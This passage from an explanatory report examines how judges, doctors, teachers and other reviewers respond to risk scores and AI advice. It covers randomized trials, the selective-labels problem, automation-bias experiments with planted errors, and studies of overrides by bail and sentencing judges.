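The example assumes that someone knows the right answer in all 1,000 cases. Courts don't, because they can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty, in which records contain an outcome only for people whom officials treated in a certain way.

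The gap affects one kind of override more than the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to test an AI system against its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid, but if an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to check.

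Assuming that the missing people would have behaved like similar people in the records can be wrong if the reviewer used information that the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 60 and jails the 40 who seem most volatile. Police later arrest 6 of the 60, or 10%. If the same rate applied to the jailed defendants, 4 of them would have been arrested, and the other 36 detentions were needless. But if the judge was good at identifying who would be arrested, perhaps 20 of the 40 would have been, and only 20 detentions were needless. Researchers can't tell from the records which figure is right, because the records don't include how the defendants behaved in the courtroom.

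Without assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, researchers can say little about how many bail judges do worse than an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, considered two extremes, first that no jailed defendant would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have. They found that the share of judges doing worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

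### Showing the output at random

One way to avoid the problem is to randomize, case by case, whether the reviewer sees the algorithm's output. A court can run such a trial because a human still makes every decision about a person's liberty. In the Dane County trial, imposing cash bail counts as correct only if the person would have been arrested after being released without it.

The method works even though nobody knows how many people received cash bail needlessly. Suppose 2,000 cases are assigned at random, so that the court sees the output in 1,000 and not in the other 1,000. Apart from sampling error, each group contains the same number, *N*, of people who would stay out of trouble if released.

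| | Output withheld | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 680 |
| Of these, later arrested | 140 | 125 |
| Of these, not arrested | 560 | 555 |
| Needless cash bail | *N* − 560 | *N* − 555 |

*N* is unknown, but it cancels out when we subtract one column from the other. Per 1,000 cases, showing the output led to 5 more needless bail orders and 15 fewer releases followed by an arrest, a net reduction of 10 errors. If a needless bail order counts *w* times as much as a release followed by an arrest, the change in total harm is 5*w* − 15. Showing the output therefore reduces total harm if *w* is below 3 and increases it if *w* is above 3.

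Ben-Michael and colleagues' result depends on some assumptions. One is that the tool's output affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant then behaved differently. Another is that what a judge saw in earlier cases doesn't influence later decisions. The researchers used only first-arrest cases to make this more plausible. But a judge who has read hundreds of PSA reports might start to weigh cases the way the points table does even when the report is missing, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

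The trial gives only a range for how the tool would perform alone, because the tool never decided a case. In 9.4% of the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail and the tool favoured release. The judge was right in all of these cases if everyone would have been arrested after release, and the tool was right in all of them if no one would have been. The difference between their error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 18.8 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by using outcomes from both halves of the trial, and D'Amour explains that they can't narrow it further without assuming more about how the judge decides.

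A range can be informative if all of it favours the same side. In Dane County, the whole range for needless cash bail favoured the judge over the tool, although showing the judge the tool made no significant difference to accuracy. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

The method also does not account for what happens after a judge sets cash bail. Defendants who pay and go home may still be arrested, and the trial then counts the bail order as correct even though it did not prevent the arrest. An earlier analysis by members of the same team distinguished defendants who would misbehave only without cash bail from those who would misbehave either way, but it required stronger assumptions.

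### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge who releases very few defendants will see very few of them arrested, even if the judge predicts behaviour badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang separate skill from leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) later miss court or get arrested. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those (15%) would do the same, the judge's departures from the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 5 percentage points. This comparison would show no difference for a judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order.

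The 15% is hard to find because the judge jailed some of the algorithm's 80. The researchers used the fact that the court assigned cases *quasi-randomly*, meaning without a lottery but with much the same result. The court operated around the clock with about 60 judges on rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got whoever was on duty. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them.

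Judges differ in how many people they free among those with scores low enough for the algorithm to release. If 11% of those freed misbehave when judges free 80% of this group, and 13% misbehave when judges free 90%, then extending the trend to 100% gives a misbehavior rate of 15%. The researchers repeated this at many score cutoffs to match the release rates of 62 judges in 37,855 cases.

The estimate depends on how far the line has to extend, which was not far in this city because many judges released nearly everyone at most cutoffs. The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who cares much more about new crimes than about missed hearings could look unskilled when the two count equally, so the researchers also tested each outcome separately.

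This design tests whether judges' overrides are better than the algorithm's own ranking, and most judges' were not. It can't show whether the algorithm helped the judges, because they all saw its scores. A judge who does worse than the algorithm might have done even worse without it. The estimates for individual judges were also generally too imprecise to identify who was good at overriding, so the method is better suited to studying a court than to appraising one judge.

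### Planting known errors

A tester can get around the problem of missing outcomes by inserting cases with a known answer. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. In a bail case, a tester might insert the mistake from the first section, a missed hearing on a day the defendant was in jail, and would know immediately whether the reviewer caught it.

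This measures the correction rate directly, but a test made up only of errors would rank Reviewer A above Reviewer B. The tester also needs cases with right answers, to see how many the reviewer wrongly changes. A small number of planted errors also gives an imprecise estimate. Someone who catches 6 out of 20 has an observed correction rate of 30%, but their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

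Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A tester can easily plant a wrongly counted hearing, because the right answer is clear, but can't easily plant a badly chosen label, such as cost in the hospital software. In some work even experts disagree about the right answer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes an insurance-claims study whose researchers could not produce a credible answer key. A good result therefore shows only that reviewers can catch mistakes of the planted type when they are about as common as in the test. Reviewers may be less alert when real errors are rarer.

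### Human alone, tool alone and human with tool

Suppose a judge alone is right in 75% of cases, a tool alone in 80%, and the judge with the tool in 78%. Someone could truthfully report either that the tool improves the judge's decisions (from 75% to 78%) or that the judge's overrides make the tool's decisions worse (from 80% to 78%).

A court deciding whether to buy the tool needs to compare the judge's decisions with and without it, which it can do by showing the tool's advice in randomly chosen cases. A legislature deciding whether to restrict overrides needs to compare the judge using the tool with the tool alone, as Angelova and colleagues did. Comparing the unaided judge with the tool is not enough for either decision, because it doesn't measure how the judge reacts to advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool that outperforms judges may not improve their decisions when they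 use it as advice, and that even a very accurate tool will have little effect if judges routinely ignore it.

In the Dane County study, "tool alone" meant the PSA's recommendations with their existing cutoffs. In cases where the judge didn't see those recommendations, the PSA called for cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. Some of the PSA's needless bail recommendations therefore came from a strict cutoff rather than poor ranking. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by matching the tool's release rate to the judges'. This may be part of why the tool did worse than the judge in Dane County and better than most judges in the other study, although the places and tools differed too.

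### Departing from a prediction for other reasons

Every test described here scores reviewers on whether they predict an outcome correctly, but prediction may not be their whole job. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can also consider punishment and deterrence. If a tool rates someone convicted of a serious assault as low risk, a judge may agree completely and still impose a prison sentence.

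The harm of a decision also varies between people with the same risk. Suppose a judge normally counts a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful detention, so the cutoff for detention is a 20% risk. A defendant with a 30% risk is the only carer for a baby, and the judge thinks detention would do twice the usual harm. The cutoff rises to 2 / (2 + 4) = 33%, so release is now the better choice. If police later arrest the defendant, the override will count as a mistake in a test based on outcomes, even though the judge accepted the tool's estimate and acted consistently on it. Local law determines whether a judge may weigh a baby's needs this way.

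Reviewers could use this defence to excuse almost any override if they offered it only after things went wrong. The ICO wants organisations to log each override with the reasons for it. If reviewers enter their reasons before the outcome is known, a tester can check the overrides based on disagreement about risk against outcomes and examine the rest separately. If a judge cites childcare when releasing some defendants, the tester can then ask why it did not count for others with the same score.

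## Experiments on when people accept or reject wrong outputs

Researchers can avoid most of the difficulties of testing judges by inventing the cases. They then know every right answer, decide which outputs will be wrong, and can show different people different advice about the same case. The conclusions an experiment like this can support depend on which groups it compares. People who receive wrong advice will usually do worse than people who receive right advice, but they may or may not do worse than people who receive no advice or who receive the same wrong advice from a colleague.

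### Students with a fallible aid

In the founding experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

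Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), according to Skitka's report to NASA. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of them (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

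The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. But students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that people follow an aid to avoid the work of checking, even when they doubt it.

The aid still improved performance overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the middle row found by subtraction.

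| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events that it missed or got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid raised the number of correct responses per event by about 0.13 when it worked and lowered it by about 0.52 when it failed. If the students' habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

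Pilots did no better than students in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. An agency that asks its staff how they would handle a doubtful output may therefore learn little about what they will do.

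### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A language model can give reasons for its answers, which might make its mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

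Graders scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, of which three had planted errors. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice.

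The training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from automation bias, but every doctor received it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Some of the loss seems avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 doctors who had AI training, cues about the model's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

In response to Qazi's trial, Zwaan and colleagues argued that inaccurate information from any source, not just an AI, would lower doctors' scores. A misleading referral letter might have the same effect. The trial can't rule this out, because no doctor received the same wrong diagnosis from a human source.

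It also had no group working without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If the doctors would have scored 80% by themselves, good advice raised their scores by about 5 points and the partly wrong advice lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, the wrong advice did them no harm, and they only missed out on the benefit of good advice.

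Other evidence makes that last possibility less likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. This is the comparison that matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, and Zwaan's objection does not affect it, because wrong advice harms patients equally whether or not a human adviser could have done the same harm. The objection matters more for the theory, because automation bias is supposed to depend partly on the advice coming from a machine.

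### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the comparison that Qazi's trial lacked. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI grader. The suggestion was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers then asked the teachers what mark the work deserved.

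The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark, on average.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Error when a colleague suggested it | Error when an AI suggested it | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.12, not significant |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the error 22% larger for harsh marks, based on a regression that adjusts for teacher characteristics such as age, subject and county. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, both estimates are reasonable, and both show a real but modest effect.

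The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, in a separate test, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The errors in the colleague column are more striking than the effect of the label. Teachers could work out the fair mark by doubling the number of correct answers, yet those who thought a colleague had suggested the 5 still gave marks 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it. This largely supports Zwaan's point, because teachers did badly with a wrong suggestion from either source, and the AI label added only a little more error in one direction.

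No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. Some teachers may also have departed from the arithmetic on purpose, since several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they mark.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to the AI only when it is harsh because they take harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is much less secure than the effect itself, for two reasons. The teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing a mark, and someone who has just accepted a grader's mark has a reason to call the grader capable. They also rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile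 with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more able.

The immigration officers in Hausman's study, described earlier, showed a similar asymmetry between release and detention, but they answered to supervisors, so the cause may be different. If the pattern is common, human review will correct more of a system's lenient mistakes than its harsh ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on review to protect the people being scored.

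### Moving part of the way

When the output is a number, a reviewer can also move towards it without accepting it. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

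*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the pathology experiment discussed earlier under strong automation bias. The experts assessed 20 images unaided, then reassessed them two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's.

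An expert can reverse a correct decision even when giving the AI's prediction less than half the weight. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose a sample has 20% and the expert estimates this correctly, but the AI predicts 40%. If the expert then moves 44% of the way towards the AI's prediction, the new estimate is about 29%, and the expert wrongly accepts the sample for testing. With too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

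In each of the 38 harmful switches described earlier, an expert was on the right side of the 25% line alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. The 7% rate is the share of all AI-assisted estimates that were harmful switches. Many of those estimates could not have been harmful switches, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong alone. When the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, experts must therefore have switched more than 7% of the time.

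Although the harmful switches outnumbered the 29 helpful ones, the experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. This is possible because the counts include only estimates that crossed the 25% line, whereas the average also reflects changes that didn't cross it, such as a move from 75% to 65% when the truth was 60%.

One weakness of the design is that no group did the task twice without AI. Experts vary a good deal when they estimate cells by eye, and some of the 38 and some of the 29 might have changed their answer two weeks later anyway.

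### Giving good advice too little weight

Whether 0.44 is too much or too little depends on how good the advice is. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

(own typical error)² / [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

When the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, the best weight to give the algorithm's estimate is 0.5. When a person's typical error is 20 points and the algorithm's is 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Someone who gives that algorithm a weight of 0.45 is using it too little, but will still move 18 points towards the mistake in a case where it is wrong by 40. People can therefore underuse an algorithm on average and still be misled when it fails, so experiments that find aversion don't necessarily contradict experiments that find deference.

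The best-known evidence of underuse is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In five experiments, participants watched an algorithm, a human, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm forecast had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had seen the algorithm make mistakes, but gave too little thought to the human's larger ones.

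In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants in that work moved about 45% of the way towards the advice on average, whereas people typically move only about 30%.

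The two papers gave people different choices. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster after seeing the algorithm fail, while Logg's could combine the advice with their own view and had not seen the algorithm fail. Logg's team also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. "Appreciation" here means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice. A weight of 0.45 is still below the ideal when the algorithm is more accurate than the person.

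Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) compared people with that ideal in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had professional radiologists read X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not reliably improve them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information and treated the two as independent when they were not.

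An invented case illustrates the second mistake. One patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI then reports a finding that, on its own, would also multiply the odds by four. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its finding adds no information and the chance is still 31%.

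A reviewer with both habits would be too confident when the AI agrees and too dismissive when it disagrees. Telling such a reviewer to trust the AI more would correct the second problem but make the first worse. A judge who has already read a defendant's criminal record may likewise take a high PSA score as further evidence, although the score mostly summarizes that record.

### The same score for different defendants

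People can also rely on the same tool more or less depending on whom it describes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave online workers brief descriptions of real defendants and asked them to predict how risky it would be to release each one. Some workers also saw a risk tool's prediction. Even these workers were less accurate than the tool, so they would have done better to copy it. Workers were also bad at judging their own accuracy and the tool's.

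The tool's influence differed by race. Seeing its predictions led participants to raise their own for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Suppose a participant would estimate two defendants' risk at 30% each, and the tool's estimate is 50% for both. If the participant moves halfway towards the tool's estimate for the Black defendant and a quarter of the way for the white defendant, the participant's estimates become 40% and 35%. A cutoff of 38% would then separate two people whom the participant and the tool had each initially rated as equally risky.

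A fairness test of the scores alone would not detect this, because it happens after the tool produces them. The participants were not judges, had no case file and made decisions that affected nobody's liberty, so the study does not measure how judges treat defendants. But it does show that an agency needs to compare both scores and final decisions by race.

### What makes deference more likely

Effort is the factor tested most directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers could compare each figure with the original table on the screen. Some could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to enter the correct figure.

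People who had to enter the right figure let more wrong figures through, but they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for who the workers were. In signal detection terms, the extra work made people less inclined to report an error without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. An agency that requires a written reason for every override should expect fewer overrides, which is harmful if its main concern is the errors that reviewers miss.

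Participants also caught fewer errors when checking was harder. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so this low figure may reflect ignorance of the rules more than deference to the AI.

Time pressure, in the form of a ten-second countdown, raised the weight the pathologists gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it, compared with 19 without it. With so few reversals, this difference in error is only suggestive.

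Among those of Beck's participants who had filled in a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, the sceptics caught more wrong figures than those with favourable views. The sceptics also changed more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall.

This evidence does not justify staffing a review office with sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and an enthusiast can do better when errors are rarer. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly changes 20%. With Beck's mix of figures, the sceptic is right 72% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only 5% of the figures are wrong, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the enthusiast 79%.

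A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect on behaviour. It also made no difference whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong, although Dietvorst's work might suggest that early mistakes would discourage people from using the AI. One likely reason is that Beck's participants could check every figure against the table, so they had less need to judge the AI by its track record. Dietvorst's participants were choosing a forecaster for events that had not happened yet. Like them, reviewers of risk scores are dealing with predictions they cannot yet check, although they can check a defendant's record.

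Experience offers some protection against accepting wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch's team in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
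|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when given an incorrect suggestion. As in Qazi's trial, the comparison is with correct suggestions, so the table does not show how they would have done without suggestions.

More experienced pathologists also gave the AI less weight in Rosbach's study. Among the Greek teachers, by contrast, years of teaching made no significant difference. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. It had no clear effect on the others, but the differences between these groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues found no sign that confidence with technology makes people better at checking its output.

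### What a laboratory task leaves out

Most of these experiments used far more errors than a working system would make. The advice was wrong in three of six cases for the doctors in Qazi's study and in 12 of 40 for the radiologists in Dratsch's. Researchers need many errors to get measurable results from a few dozen participants, but people may be less alert when errors are rare, as Bainbridge warned about control rooms. In that respect, the experiments may understate how often people defer to wrong advice.

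In other respects, the experiments may exaggerate automation bias. The Greek teachers marked one exercise by a student they would never meet, and the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey. Beck's participants earned £1.95 and saw ten tables. None of these participants had time to discover that the tool was bad at a particular kind of case, as a daily user might. A pathologist with a difficult slide can normally take longer or ask a colleague, and the pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of cases waiting rather than an on-screen countdown.

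The participants also had nobody to answer to, so the experiments leave out the fear of blame, described earlier, that can make a judge follow a tool without trusting it. They also leave out the opposite pressure from colleagues who consider the tool a nuisance.

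## What judges do with risk scores

Unlike most participants in those experiments, judges have a case file and a reputation to lose. In studies of several US courts, judges often departed from the risk scores, and in two states the тools' influence shrank over time. It is harder to tell whether the departures improved decisions, and the two strongest studies of that question reach opposite answers.

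### Kentucky's judges went back to their habits

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson used more than one million criminal cases to study the effects of Kentucky's 2011 law on bail recommendations. In the law's first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

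The law had less effect on how many defendants went home. Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which can happen because many defendants pay their bail. Suppose judges release 13 more defendants in every 100 without requiring money. If 10 of them would have paid bail anyway, only three more people go home.

Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. A court that releases more people should expect some increase in both, so the rise doesn't show that judges released the wrong people, but it may be one reason they became cautious again. Their return to caution is hard to reconcile with Albright's theory that the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame, because that protection should last as long as the law does. Perhaps judges felt less protected after people they had released were arrested.

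Black defendants gained less from the new leniency. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study described above, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), a 2019 paper by Albright found that judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson, however, found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for different regional trends.

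These findings can both be true, partly because bail without money and detention are different outcomes. Differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendation, which Albright gives as the reason for the wider gap, may also reconcile them. Suppose judges in a mostly white county follow 80% of lenient recommendations, judges in a mixed county follow 50%, and no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. If lenient recommendations go to 90 white and 10 Black defendants in the first county and 50 of each in the second, judges follow them for 97 of the 140 white defendants (69%) and 33 of the 60 Black defendants (55%). An analysis within each county would show no gap.

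The cause of the gap makes little difference to the defendants, but it affects which remedy would work. Training judges to treat defendants alike would not close a gap that arises because whole counties ignore the recommendation.

### Virginia's judges had other aims

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, mainly to send fewer low-risk people to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the pair found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time.

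When judges departed from the tool, they tended to be more lenient towards people who were young, married or employed, and they gave Black defendants longer sentences. Pruss notes that following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences.

Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that only predicts reoffending will give younger defendants higher risk scores. But sentencing judges also consider how much punishment a defendant deserves, and may think a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime.

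That defence does not apply to racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the longer sentences for Black defendants may reflect judges' bias against people outside their own group. Some of the gap might arise because defendants with the same score can differ in the seriousness of their crimes, but a court that lets judges depart from a tool still needs to check for such a gap.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. However, the simulation assumes that the people judges imprisoned were no more dangerous than people with the same score who stayed free, so the true increase in reoffending may be larger.

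An average effect can also hide large differences between judges. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool, although others had hailed it as a national model. The judges they surveyed were also divided over whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

### A trial that changed decisions but not accuracy

The randomised trial in Dane County gives better evidence of the effect of a recommendation. The table covers the 1,891 cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed. A signature bond means release without paying money.

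| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not he or she saw the tool's recommendation, but seeing it affected who got cash bail. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it.

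The rise in agreement is too large to be due to chance, but the judge's error rate did not change. If about six in every 100 decisions changed to match the tool and the number of errors stayed the same, about three of those changes corrected an error and three introduced one. The real numbers could differ somewhat, because a trial of this size cannot precisely measure a small change in errors.

The tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, and its overall error rate was significantly higher for missed hearings and for violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which did worse than the judge too. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

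The trial's main weakness is that very few judges took part. Ben-Michael and colleagues mostly refer to "the judge", in the singular. Almost two thousand cases can show much about how one or a few judges respond to a tool, but very little about how much judges differ. The analysis also leaves out the other conditions a Dane County judge can set, such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. If the PSA helped the judge choose those conditions, the trial's figures would not show it.

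### Overrides that did worse than chance

Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used its own risk tool. The tool recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Of these defendants, 54% went free anyway, while 12% of those the tool recommended releasing stayed in jail. Overall, the outcome differed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. Release rates fell by 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed to detention, which shows that the judges were not ignoring the tool.

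In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the judges' existing release rates. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

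For 69% of judges, the results were worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The working paper also estimates that 14.7% of defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone. Of the defendants actually released, 15.9% misbehaved. If both figures are exact, the detained defendants would have misbehaved at a lower rate than the released ones did.

The figures are too imprecise to establish such an extraordinary failure. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points in either direction, which is larger than the gap. A more cautious reading is that the judges' choice of whom to jail had little to do with risk. The share of judges who did worse than random selection could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only missed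 hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent offences, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society.

Money bail complicates the result because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who cannot pay as detained. If a judge sets a modest sum, expecting the defendant to pay it and go home, but the defendant is too poor, the study records a decision to detain. The judges' reports included no information about what defendants could afford. Some apparent prediction errors may therefore be misjudgments of what a defendant could pay, although the defendant ends up in jail either way.

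### What set the better judges apart

A few good results among 62 judges could be luck, so the researchers checked whether judges who did well in the first half of their cases also did well in the second. They did, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers divided the 62 into a stronger and a weaker group. They put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the stronger group probably contains some judges who did slightly worse than it. The stronger group still lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

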